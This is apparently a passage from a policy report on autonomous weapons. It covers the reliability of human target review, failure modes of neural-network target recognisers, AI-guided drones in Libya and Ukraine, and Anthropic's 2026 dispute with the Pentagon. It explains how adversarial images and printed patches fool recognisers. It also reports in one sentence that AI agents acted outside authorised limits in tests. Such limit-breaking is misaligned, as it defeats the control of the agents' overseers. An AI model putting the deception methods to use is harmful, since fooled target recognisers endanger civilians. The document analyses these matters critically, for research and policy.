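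In Gaza, the army could have checked its targets more thoroughly. According to the magazine, officers in earlier wars had to cross-check the evidence that a target was a senior militant before they could authorise an attack on him. The army chose to drop this requirement when it expanded the list from a few dozen people to tens of thousands. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours. If a proper review took an hour, a hundred officers working eight hours a day would need about 46 days. This would have slowed the bombing considerably, but it was possible, and if the army could not spare the officers, it could have shortened the list.

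The answer is weaker for the Vincennes. Nobody had ordered the crew to skip a check, and the correct altitude was on a display the air-defence officer could have read in a second. Better screens and more practice would have helped, but a captain who believes a fighter is a minute or two away will always have to rely on what others tell him. Meaningful control may be impossible in some emergencies, whether or not the weapon is autonomous.

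Critics also risk calling control "meaningful" only when it works. If every wrongful attack that a person approved counts as an attack without meaningful control, no case could count against their position. To avoid this, they need to say beforehand what an operator must know, how long a review must take and who may overrule it. An army could then test its reviewers, as it tests its software, by adding files on people it knows to be civilians to the list, with safeguards against a real strike, and counting how many the officers approve.

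## Machine vision: how target recognisers fail

Patriot's software classified objects by criteria that programmers had written. Nobody can write criteria that describe a tank from every angle and in every light, so engineers building a weapon that finds tanks in camera images train a neural network on labelled examples instead. Such networks do very well in some tests, but they can fail badly on images unlike their training examples, often while reporting high confidence.

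### From an image to a confidence score

A learned recogniser works in roughly these steps.

1. The camera delivers the image as a grid of numbers, which record the brightness or colour of each point.
2. The network combines these numbers in many layers of simple arithmetic. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures, and later layers to combinations of them.
3. The last layer produces a raw score for every class in the network's list, such as "tank", "lorry" and "bus".
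4. A formula converts the raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. The class with the highest percentage becomes the label, and its percentage is the confidence score.

During training, a program gradually adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the correct labels score higher. Nobody specifies which features the network should use, so it can learn to use any that separate the classes in the training images.

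The usual formula for the last step is

confidence in class i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_n))

where s_i is the raw score for class i and n is the number of classes. If the raw scores are 8 for "tank", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus", the confidence in "tank" is 99.7%. It is also 99.7% if the scores are 2, −4 and −5, because only the differences between them matter. The percentages must add up to 100 even if the picture shows a tractor, which is not on the list. High confidence therefore means that one label fits much better than the other labels available, and the best label may still fit badly.

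Engineers can check whether a recogniser's confidence scores match its accuracy. If it correctly identifies 90% of the images to which it gives a score of 90%, that score is a fair estimate of the chance that it is right, but only for images like those tested.

### Images made to deceive

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images that meant nothing to people but that AlexNet, a well-known network, classed as familiar objects with near certainty. AlexNet had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs. A program made random changes to images, kept the changes that raised the network's confidence in one of the classes, and repeated this for thousands of generations.

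When the program altered individual pixels, the images looked like television static. After 20,000 generations the network's median confidence in them was about 22%, but images for 45 of the 1,000 classes scored at least 99%. When the program drew regular patterns instead, the median reached 88% after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs. The examples on the paper's first page all scored at least 99.6%.

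One image that the network classed as a baseball had red stitching on a white background. The program had found features that distinguish baseballs from the other 999 classes, and these were enough for a high score without the rest of the ball. Some of the images also fooled a second network with a different design.

The researchers retrained the networks with the deceptive images as a separate class. With networks that read handwritten digits, the program could still find new images that fooled them, even after many rounds of retraining.

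This was a laboratory result with an old network that got 43% of ordinary test photographs wrong. The researchers could also check the network's scores as often as they liked and feed images straight into it, whereas an enemy has to deceive a camera on a moving aircraft. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a more realistic test. Researchers designed disruptive patches on a computer, printed them and tried them outdoors against software that finds vehicles from the air. The study focuses on the difference between a patch's effect on a computer and its effect in aerial images. Simulating weather during the design did not necessarily make the patches more effective.

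Deceiving a weapon in the field is harder than deceiving a network on a laptop. But enemies who capture a drone may be able to take their time searching for patterns that deceive it, and a pattern that fools one drone will probably fool its copies, because they share the same faults. A patch that hides a tank mostly harms the army that sent the drone, while a pattern that makes something harmless look like a target is more dangerous to civilians.

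### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

A network can also learn the wrong features without anyone trying to deceive it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested this on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used to compare recognisers for more than 25 years. Good networks now get about 99% of the images right. Shaya blanked out the middle of every image, including the whole vehicle, and trained and tested a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. It still identified 73.3% of the vehicles correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

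In MSTAR, the ground around each vehicle looked much the same in the training and test images, so a network could use the ground to identify the vehicle. Researchers had known about this flaw since at least 2004. Shaya found the same flaw in a newer dataset, which has 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scenery. With the vehicles removed from the images, a network still identified the vehicle type correctly 63.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

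This does no harm in a test where the ground stays the same, so an ordinary accuracy figure does not reveal it. Shaya then trained networks on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested them around factories, in towns and in woodland. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. A network given only a square around the vehicle did better in the new places, at 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the full-image network.

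However, background explains only a small part of the drop. Accuracy fell by 74 percentage points, and removing most of the background recovered 8. Background's true share may be larger, because the squares left some ground around most vehicles. Most of the loss must have come from other differences between the scenes, so an army that trained its recognisers only on cut-out vehicles would still have a serious problem.

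More specialised training did not help either. Shaya tried a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images instead of ordinary photographs. It matched the ordinary network on complete MSTAR images but did better when the vehicle was missing, so it had learned more from the ground. A buyer comparing only the usual test scores would have found no difference between the two networks.

### New angles, new places and snow

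Distribution shift is any difference between the data a recogniser was trained on and the data it processes in use. Shaya's change of scenery is one example. The best-known military example dates from December 2021. The usual account, which is inaccurate, is that a US Air Force recogniser was supposedly 90% accurate but was right only 25% of the time.

The original report, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, quotes Major General Daniel Simpson's account of the test. An experimental program did well with images from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right "maybe about 25 percent" of the time. The 90% was the program's own confidence score, not its measured accuracy. Simpson was describing a test, although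 Military Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions".

The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the test does not show which mattered. Simpson blamed the training data. According to Defense One, it is much easier to collect pictures of pedestrians from every angle, as makers of driverless cars do, than pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles.

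Shaya's measurements suggest that the viewing angle alone could have caused much of the loss in accuracy. He trained networks on the same number of images per vehicle, taken at one or more of four downward viewing angles, and tested them at the other angles. Networks trained at a single angle were 83–89% accurate at that angle. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% when it was 30 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

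He also found that when most types of vehicle had training images at the test angle, the network recognised the remaining types less accurately than when no type had such images. With a 45-degree gap between training and test angles, accuracy on these types fell from 22.4% to 9%, because the network labelled most images of them as better-documented vehicles. Armies will usually have more pictures of some vehicles than of others. If an army has photographed enemy tanks from above but has few such pictures of local farm vehicles, its recogniser may label a farm vehicle as a tank.

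Suppose an army had put the Air Force's program in a drone, and the drone had attacked a lorry that it mistook for a missile launcher. The recogniser would have failed, and so would whoever deployed it without testing it on images taken from above. Training it on such images would probably have reduced these mistakes. A person with a clear picture might also have refused the attack, in which case the example doesn't settle whether the problem is autonomy or reliability. If the screen showed only "missile launcher, 90%", the person might well have approved the attack, which would support the view that the problem is reliability. The harm would depend on how many drones carried the program, since they would all have the same gap in their training.

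The other often-quoted figures come from a Bloomberg story of February 2024, *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven*, about a Pentagon programme that has developed AI for finding targets since 2017. An extract posted by OODA Loop (2024) describes an exercise in 2020 in which Maven's software picked out a disused tank in satellite images for soldiers to confirm before the target was sent to a rocket launcher. Bloomberg reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%. In snow, Maven's figure fell to about 30%. Its training images came mostly from deserts, which may explain part of the fall.

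Soldiers may also find tanks harder to identify in snow, so it would be unfair to compare Maven's 30% with their 84%. The rate of correct identification does not show how often Maven labelled other objects as tanks. Later in 2024, a general in the corps that tested Maven gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. His soldiers retested it every 90 days.

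Maven has changed since then, but no newer accuracy figures appear to be public. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA, the US agency that built Maven's vision models, lists improving them "to meet or exceed human" performance among the goals it has helped with, but this is the agency's own claim. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as would have been possible before. This figure measures speed rather than accuracy. People are still responsible for checking the software's labels.

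Three groups of researchers published tests on aerial, infrared or thermal images in 2026. Two of them compared familiar with unfamiliar data.

- Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained software to find vehicles in infrared images taken from drones, and tested it on two collections from elsewhere.
- Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, trained software to find drones in thermal images. This is the task of an anti-drone defence, not of an attack drone.

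Both groups used a score from 0 to 100, which is higher when software finds more objects, locates them more accurately and raises fewer false alarms. They scored location differently, so the rows below are not comparable.

| Test | Data like the training data | Unfamiliar data |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle types in radar images (Shaya) | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct |
| Vehicles in infrared images (Eker and colleagues) | 63.3 | 50.8 from a similar viewpoint, 25.6 from much lower down |
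| Drones in thermal images (Lenhard and colleagues) | 74.7 | 73.2 on one collection, 1.0 on another |

The last row shows how hard it can be to foresee which changes matter. The same thermal detector did almost as well as before on one new collection and found practically nothing on another, though an operator might reasonably have expected it to work with either. Lenhard and colleagues suspect that false colours in the second collection contributed, but its camera angles and scenery also differed, so they could not be sure.

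*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available software on 3,316 frames of military video from France and snowy parts of Norway. The frames had never been public, so the software could not have learned from them. The software only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a bus. The best result was 29.3 out of 100. On a stricter score, none of the software reached 10 on small objects filmed from the air.

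The software had learned mostly from civilian pictures, so this result does not estimate how well a finished weapon would do. It also lost some marks for harmless errors, such as leaving the gun barrel out of the box it drew around a tank. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military recognisers still need training on military images.

*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), from SCSP, an American group that promotes the use of AI in national security, argues that computer vision "has finally caught up to the ambition" and that slow institutions are now the obstacle. The report is about software that helps analysts notice changes and track objects. Its claim is compatible with the poor results above, since an analyst can dismiss a false alarm, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack in response to one.

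### When targets are rare

Even a recogniser that works well can produce mostly false alarms if targets are rare. Suppose a drone flies over 1,000 objects, 20 of which are targets, and its recogniser correctly classifies 95% of targets and 95% of other objects. It flags 19 of the 20 targets, but also 49 of the other 980 objects. Only 19 of its 68 alarms, or 28%, are correct.

| Object | Number | Flagged as a target | Not flagged |
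|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Other objects | 980 | 49 | 931 |
| Total | 1,000 | 68 | 932 |

The recogniser classifies 950 of the 1,000 objects correctly, so it is 95% accurate. But software that never flagged anything would classify 980 correctly. For 95% of the recogniser's alarms to be correct while it still finds 19 targets, engineers would have to reduce the false alarms from 49 to one.

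The confidence score does not solve this problem. Suppose the engineers had tested the recogniser on 500 targets and 500 other objects, and it had flagged 475 of the targets and 25 of the other objects. In that test, 95% of its alarms would have been correct, and a confidence score of 95% would have matched that result. But over the 1,000 objects on the ground, the recogniser would give the same score to alarms that are mostly wrong.

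A person who reviews the alarms can filter out most of the false ones. If the reviewer is also right 95% of the time, and makes mistakes independently of the software, they will approve about 18 of the 19 real targets and two or three of the 49 others. About 88% of approved attacks would then be on real targets. This estimate is optimistic, because a lorry that resembles a tank in the only available picture may mislead both the software and the reviewer, and automation bias would make the reviewer less likely to object.

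Targets are usually rare in the images that armies collect. In 2022, the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Armies need software to search this many images, but the more ordinary objects it checks, the more false alarms it will produce.

### Why testing cannot cover every battlefield

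How a vehicle looks to a sensor depends on, among other things, the season, time of day, weather, viewing angle, height, type of ground, smoke, camouflage, damage and the sensor's settings. If each of these ten factors has only five values, there are nearly 10 million combinations, and testers would have to repeat each combination many times to detect a rare error. An enemy can also add an eleventh factor by covering its tanks with something new.

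Testers do not need to try every combination of conditions if they can assume that similar conditions give similar results. That assumption often holds, but Shaya's results show that it can fail. Networks trained at a viewing angle of 45 degrees got 72% right at 30 degrees but only 42% right at 60 degrees, though both angles differ from 45 by the same amount. A tester who tried only 30 degrees and assumed the same accuracy at 60 would have overestimated it by 30 percentage points.

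Fixing one weakness can also create another. When Liezenga and colleagues trained one of the programs further on civilian drone footage, its score on images taken from the air rose from 17.5 to 27.1, but its score on images taken from the ground fell from 26.9 to 18.9. This result partly supports Wallach's warning that engineers must repeat their tests after each change.

### Can limits keep a recogniser inside its tested range?

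Supporters of the reply can accept all of this and still say that an army only needs a recogniser that works where the army uses it. Scharre thought in 2016 that armies could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles in places without civilians, such as undersea, if they put enough limits on where and when the weapons could operate.

Limits on where a recogniser is used can help considerably. If a commander sends the recogniser from the example to a stretch of desert with 20 tanks and 20 other objects, it will flag 19 tanks and one other object, so 95% of its alarms will be correct with the same software. Lenhard and colleagues' main detector missed 12% of drones in footage with water in the background, but 64% in footage with buildings. Limits on when a recogniser is used can help too. The detector missed 38% of drones when their temperature differed clearly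 from their surroundings and 65% when it did not, so a commander might avoid the hours when a target and its background are equally warm.

An army can also extend the tested range by collecting images of the place where it expects to fight. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from each new collection to the training data, the scores rose from 50.8 to 67.5 and from 25.6 to 52.3. Ordinary colour photographs, which are easier to obtain, also helped. The best scores were 62.4 and 41.6 after the researchers converted the photographs into artificial infrared images and, in some versions, added grey copies. These results are good evidence for the reply when an army has time to prepare and access to the area, but it may have neither if a war starts unexpectedly.

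People also notice mistakes more easily when AI is used for a narrow task. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, General Luke Cropsey of the US Air Force argues that operators who use AI for a restricted task can have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. This is a reason to restrict supervised systems to narrow tasks, but it does little to help when a drone has lost its radio link and its operator can no longer check the results.

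The reply overlooks that place, time and target type do not fully describe a recogniser's tested range. The networks that scored 99% on MSTAR had learned partly from the ground around the vehicles, so their range depended on the ground as well as the vehicles. A commander who read only the score and the list of vehicles would not have known this. Even "mountains" may be too broad a description, since Lenhard and colleagues found that their software detected drones more reliably against the sky than against forested slopes in the same type of footage.

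Better testing can reveal some of these limits. Shaya recommends that researchers publish test results for the background alone and for the target alone, and state how far the test angles were from the training angles. Designers could then program a drone to approach only from an angle at which the recogniser works. They cannot control smoke, fresh snow or vehicles that drive into the area after launch, so the drone would also need a reliable way to detect changed conditions and break off. It could not rely on a high confidence score for this, because the Air Force's program reported 90% confidence while it was wrong three times out of four.

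An enemy that knows the limits on a weapon's use can also move its vehicles to places where the recogniser works badly. The commander must then give up those targets or use the weapon in conditions it wasn't tested in.

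## Attack drones in Libya and Ukraine

Tests on stored images show how image-recognition software can fail, but not how often armies let it choose targets in war. The best-known reports of armies doing this come from Libya and Ukraine. These reports are hard to interpret because most of the information comes from armies and manufacturers, and because people often call a drone autonomous when its pilot had already picked the target.

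### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government began an offensive against the troops of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating soldiers. It said the attackers had used remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", such as the Kargu-2, and other loitering munitions. According to the panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

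The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. A pilot can fly it by hand, but its manufacturer, STM, has also advertised machine learning that lets it attack vehicles or people. Several news outlets concluded that a machine might have attacked people on its own for the first time.

The panel did not go that far. Its "or" leaves open which drones made which attacks, and "remotely engaged" could describe a pilot at a screen. Its statement about connectivity describes the drones' programming, not any particular strike. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) noted that the panel also did not specify whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reproduces an article from The Verge that reports that Haftar's forces suffered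 "significant casualties", but the panel used those words for the forces' Pantsir air-defence systems.

The panel's sources for this passage were also weak. A footnote to its account of the fighting lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, a French commentary, points out that the panel worked mostly from a distance because of the war and the pandemic. It is hard to see how anyone could have known that the drones were flying without an operator unless they had intercepted the radio signals. According to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, STM denied that its drone had attacked autonomously, though the company had an obvious interest in denying it.

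The Verge interviewed two experts who read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought that the panel had heavily implied the use of machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that a Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, but said that outsiders did not know whether it had. McDonald's reading is safer because, as Kallenborn observed, a Kargu-2 looks the same whether a pilot or its software is controlling it, so even an eyewitness might not have been able to tell.

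In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Heller lists Libya among the places where armies have used weapons "with a fully autonomous mode", which does not mean that the armies switched that mode on. He adds that it is unclear whether Russia's Lancet drones or Ukraine's Punisher drones have ever operated fully autonomously.

### How terminal guidance works

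With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone only over the last stretch, which engineers call terminal guidance. Manufacturers can add this to an ordinary drone by attaching a small module with a chip and sometimes a camera, as a speaker explained in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War*.

*Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese article published by VTC News in January 2026, describes a strike with a drone called Bumblebee near the border village of Borysivka.

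1. A reconnaissance drone saw signs that a Russian drone crew had moved into some abandoned warehouses. Two pilots attacked with ordinary drones, but Russian jamming broke the radio links and the drones crashed.
2. A third pilot flew a Bumblebee to the site. His navigator compared the camera picture with a digital map and confirmed the building.
3. The pilot locked on to the building and flipped a switch that gave control to the software.
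4. The drone dived. Near the ground it lost contact with the crew, but the software kept the building in view and corrected the course.
5. The drone hit an outer wall and exploded. It is unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

The software mainly tracks the target by finding, in each new picture, the object that the pilot marked in an earlier one. It can do this without identifying what the object is. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon as this report uses the term, because a person selected the target, even though nobody could call off the attack at the end.

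The software typically took over for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine ordered in 2024, only about 10,000 (0.5 per cent) definitely used AI guidance. The method has since spread. In 2026, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment said that many of the country's drones could lock on to a target, according to a Bulgarian summary of his interview (Dnes.bg, *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал*). People still mostly choose the targets.

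### Drones that search for their own targets

A searching drone takes over the choice as well as the steering.

| Stage | Terminal guidance | Searching drone |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The crew know roughly where to look | Operators load a route or a site, and software trained on certain types of target |
| Finding a target | The pilot sees an object on the screen and marks it | The software compares objects in view with the types it has learned |
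| Last stretch | The software follows the marked object | The software steers towards the object it selected |
| Typical mistake | The drone loses the marked object and hits something nearby | The drone attacks something that was never a target |

Harpy has long searched in this way, but for radar signals. The newer drones search camera images for objects, and image recognisers have the weaknesses described in the previous section.

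Ukrainian sources have reported several such Russian systems since 2025. In the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert describes a Russian swarm drone that selects its own targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six. Ukraine's defence intelligence agency describes the V2U drone in similar terms, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes a Ukrainian general's claim that the Shahed MS001, a long-range attack drone, "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands".

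Ukraine has made similar claims about its own weapons. In May 2025 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, announced a "mother drone" that carries two attack drones up to 300 kilometres and can find and strike targets by itself. The Institute for the Study of War considered it unclear how autonomous the drone really was. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hidden in lorries attacked Russian air bases. Ukraine said that some drones that lost their signal used AI to follow their planned route, and that their warheads triggered automatically when they detected their targets.

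All these claims come from Ukrainian officials, experts or companies, and no independent test of any of the systems appears to be public.

The best-documented case is an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026, New York Times) reports that a small Russian drone called Molniya flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two other people. According to Ukrainian officers and investigators, operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station, where software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks.

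Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same investigation, reports that the drone had no antenna for an operator and that none of the roughly six drones in its group was transmitting. This makes a pilot on a radio link very unlikely, but a drone flying to fixed coordinates would not need a pilot either. Investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, called it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but the drone could have used it just for navigation or terminal guidance. The code is stronger evidence, because Ukrainian officials say it showed which types of object the drone was trained to attack.

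Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones and photographed the computers, which Nvidia identified. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article, and the account of the code comes from one side in the war. Even if that account is correct, people chose the petrol station and the software chose only what to hit there, a much narrower choice than Harpy makes when it searches a large area.

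### Hit rates and mistakes

The most widely cited hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. With autonomous navigation, including terminal guidance, strikes reportedly succeeded about 70–80% of the time, compared with 10–20% for drones that pilots steered all the way. Crews could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. CSIS describes this as a three- to fourfold improvement, but its percentages work out to between 3.5 and 8 times.

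The study behind these figures draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, not on a controlled trial, and the manufacturers benefit if their products look effective. Its summary doesn't give the number of flights, and it counts a strike as successful if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius". Jamming also makes results hard to check. A supplier of targeting software told The Christian Science Monitor that video could not always confirm strikes near heavily jammed targets. His company had sold more than 15,000 copies, and he was certain that drones using the software had destroyed three tanks and hit many supply targets.

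People who use or build the technology have been less enthusiastic. A pilot in Ukraine's 110th Brigade called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that handles moving vehicles badly, according to Euromaidan Press. One Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away, whereas CSIS had reported an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. The two figures may refer to different cameras or different weather. A large improvement is still plausible, because ordinary drones often fail when they lose their signal, and terminal guidance directly addresses that problem.

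A hit rate measures how often drones hit what the pilot marked, not how often the pilot marked the right target. Suppose pilots mark the wrong object 4 times in 100. If 15 of every 100 drones hit what the pilot marked, an average of 0.6 will hit the wrong object. If software raises the number of hits to 75, an average of 3 will. The share of hits that are wrong remains 4%, but more of the pilots' mistakes end in strikes, as do more of their correct choices.

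Public sources document few errors by the software itself. The clearest example is in a video from January 2024, in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked on to an armoured vehicle but swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The Institute for the Study of War cites it as an example of problems with the drone's lock-on mode. This is only one video, and armies have good reason to publish their successes rather than their failures. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often drones searching for targets in Ukraine attacked the wrong thing.

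### How jamming removes recall

A drone's radio link carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. When jamming cuts the link, an ordinary drone will probably miss or crash, so armies want software that can finish the attack. One Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that without such software he could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away (*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, 2025). But a pilot needs the same link to call off an attack, so the jamming that makes armies want autonomy also leaves the pilot unable to stop the drone.

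CSIS reports that Ukrainian operators can override the software, but this is a safeguard only while the link to the drone works. In a demonstration that the NZ Herald describes, a drone chased a man on a motorcycle until his colleagues switched off its tracking. Jamming could have prevented them from doing so, and could also have prevented the American crew over Kosovo from steering their weapon away from the church.

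Supporters of the reply can point out that nobody can recall an artillery shell either. This is a good answer for terminal guidance, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 1,000 metres in 36 seconds, towards something a person has just looked at. The answer is weaker for a searching drone. At the same speed, the Russian swarm drone would take 48 minutes to fly its full 80-kilometre range, and it would choose a target in a place that may have changed since launch. The drones in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna for communicating with an operator, so nobody could have recalled them even without jamming.

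An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worries that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could threaten friendly forces or civilians if something goes wrong. He expects armies to need operators for some time, at least to guide drones to the right area.

As an alternative to autonomy, both armies have turned to drones that pilots control through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect. The pilot still sees the video feed and can turn the drone away until the last moment. But the cable limits the drone's range. Armies also want autonomy because pilots have become prime targets, and Ukraine, which has fewer troops than Russia, wants to keep its soldiers out of direct combat.

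An army could also program its drones to break off whenever they lose contact. The reply depends on this kind of restraint, but if CSIS's figures are roughly right, the army could lose most of the hits that terminal guidance adds under jamming. An army short of soldiers will be tempted to let the drones continue.

Testing is difficult for a similar reason. An Estonian team working on drones for Ukraine found that its carefully tuned device was obsolete within three months because jamming had improved, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Ukrainian companies have to keep retraining their recognition software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage. An error rate may therefore be out of date by the time a company has measured it.

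### What the public evidence can answer

The four questions have no reliable answers for Libya, because no outside observer knows whether a Kargu-2 chose a target or what it hit. They can be partly answered for the two cases from Ukraine.

| Question | Lancet-3, January 2024 | Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed? | Apparently the tracking of a target that a person had chosen | The drone's steering around a building; whether its recogniser also failed is unknown |
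| Would a person approving each attack have prevented it? | No, because the operator had already chosen the vehicle; a pilot steering to the end might have corrected the course | Unknown, but probably not if the operators had orders to hit the petrol station |
| Would a better recogniser have prevented it? | Probably, if it had kept track of the vehicle | Probably not, if the drone was looking for the tanks it was trained to find |
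| How much harm could follow before anyone could intervene? | One explosion | One explosion per drone, with about six drones in the group and no way to recall them |

The Lancet-3 case supports the reply, because a person had approved the target and with better software the drone would probably have hit it. The support is only slight, since the drone apparently hit nothing but debris by mistake.

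The Zaporizhzhia attack supports the critics' premise that nobody can stop these weapons in time, but it is poor evidence that they mistake one object for another. Local air defence officials say that Russia had been aiming its test drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. If so, the main fault lay with the people who sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. Better object recognition might have made the attack worse by helping the drone reach the tanks.

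To answer the questions about approval and recognition, investigators would need to know what the operators intended and what the software had selected when the drone hit the wall. They would need the operators' orders and a record of the drone's last seconds, and neither appears to be public.

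## Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026: whether current AI models are reliable enough

The AI in Ukraine's drones mostly does one narrow job, finding or following an object in a camera picture. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fell out over whether a much more general kind of AI could run a weapon. Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which learns patterns from huge amounts of text and can carry out tasks as well as answer questions if it has access to other programs. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted the company to drop both prohibitions.

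### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's chief executive refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to defending democracy. He thought that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to help the Pentagon make the systems more reliable, but wrote that it had not accepted.

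He used "fully autonomous weapons" to mean those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate the choice of targets and the attack. This is narrower than this report's definition, because it would probably exclude a weapon with a supervisor who can halt it.

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. He did not call them wrong in themselves, and his objection would no longer apply if the models became reliable enough. He objected to mass surveillance because it is incompatible with democratic values, which better software would not change. He also emphasized reliability in his private emails to the Pentagon. In January he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary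 Judgment* (2026).

He also argued that, without oversight, fully autonomous weapons cannot be relied on to show the critical judgement that trained troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today". More accurate recognition would not fully answer this, because someone or something still has to decide whether to attack a correctly identified target, as with the radar beside a block of flats. This argument is closer to the critics' position, but it is also conditional, since someone might build the guardrails.

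Anthropic had other motives besides reliability. The company said that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values". In a January essay, Amodei had called for "bright red lines" on surveillance and autonomous weapons to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". A perfectly reliable weapon would not ease that worry, and might make it worse.

The statement's main weakness is that it gives no figures. Amodei did not say how often Claude would choose the wrong target, in which setting, or what error rate would be acceptable. "Fully autonomous weapons" could include a boat that hunts submarines and a drone that hunts people in a city, and a model might be reliable enough for one but not the other. Still, if nobody has shown that a product works for a particular use, its manufacturer does not need an error rate to refuse that use.

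AI developers reported in 2026 that some of their agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had acted outside authorised limits in tests. This is evidence that instructions do not always keep agents within those limits, but it does not establish how often a weapon would attack the wrong target.

### The Pentagon's argument

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". In a speech that month, he said the Pentagon would not employ AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

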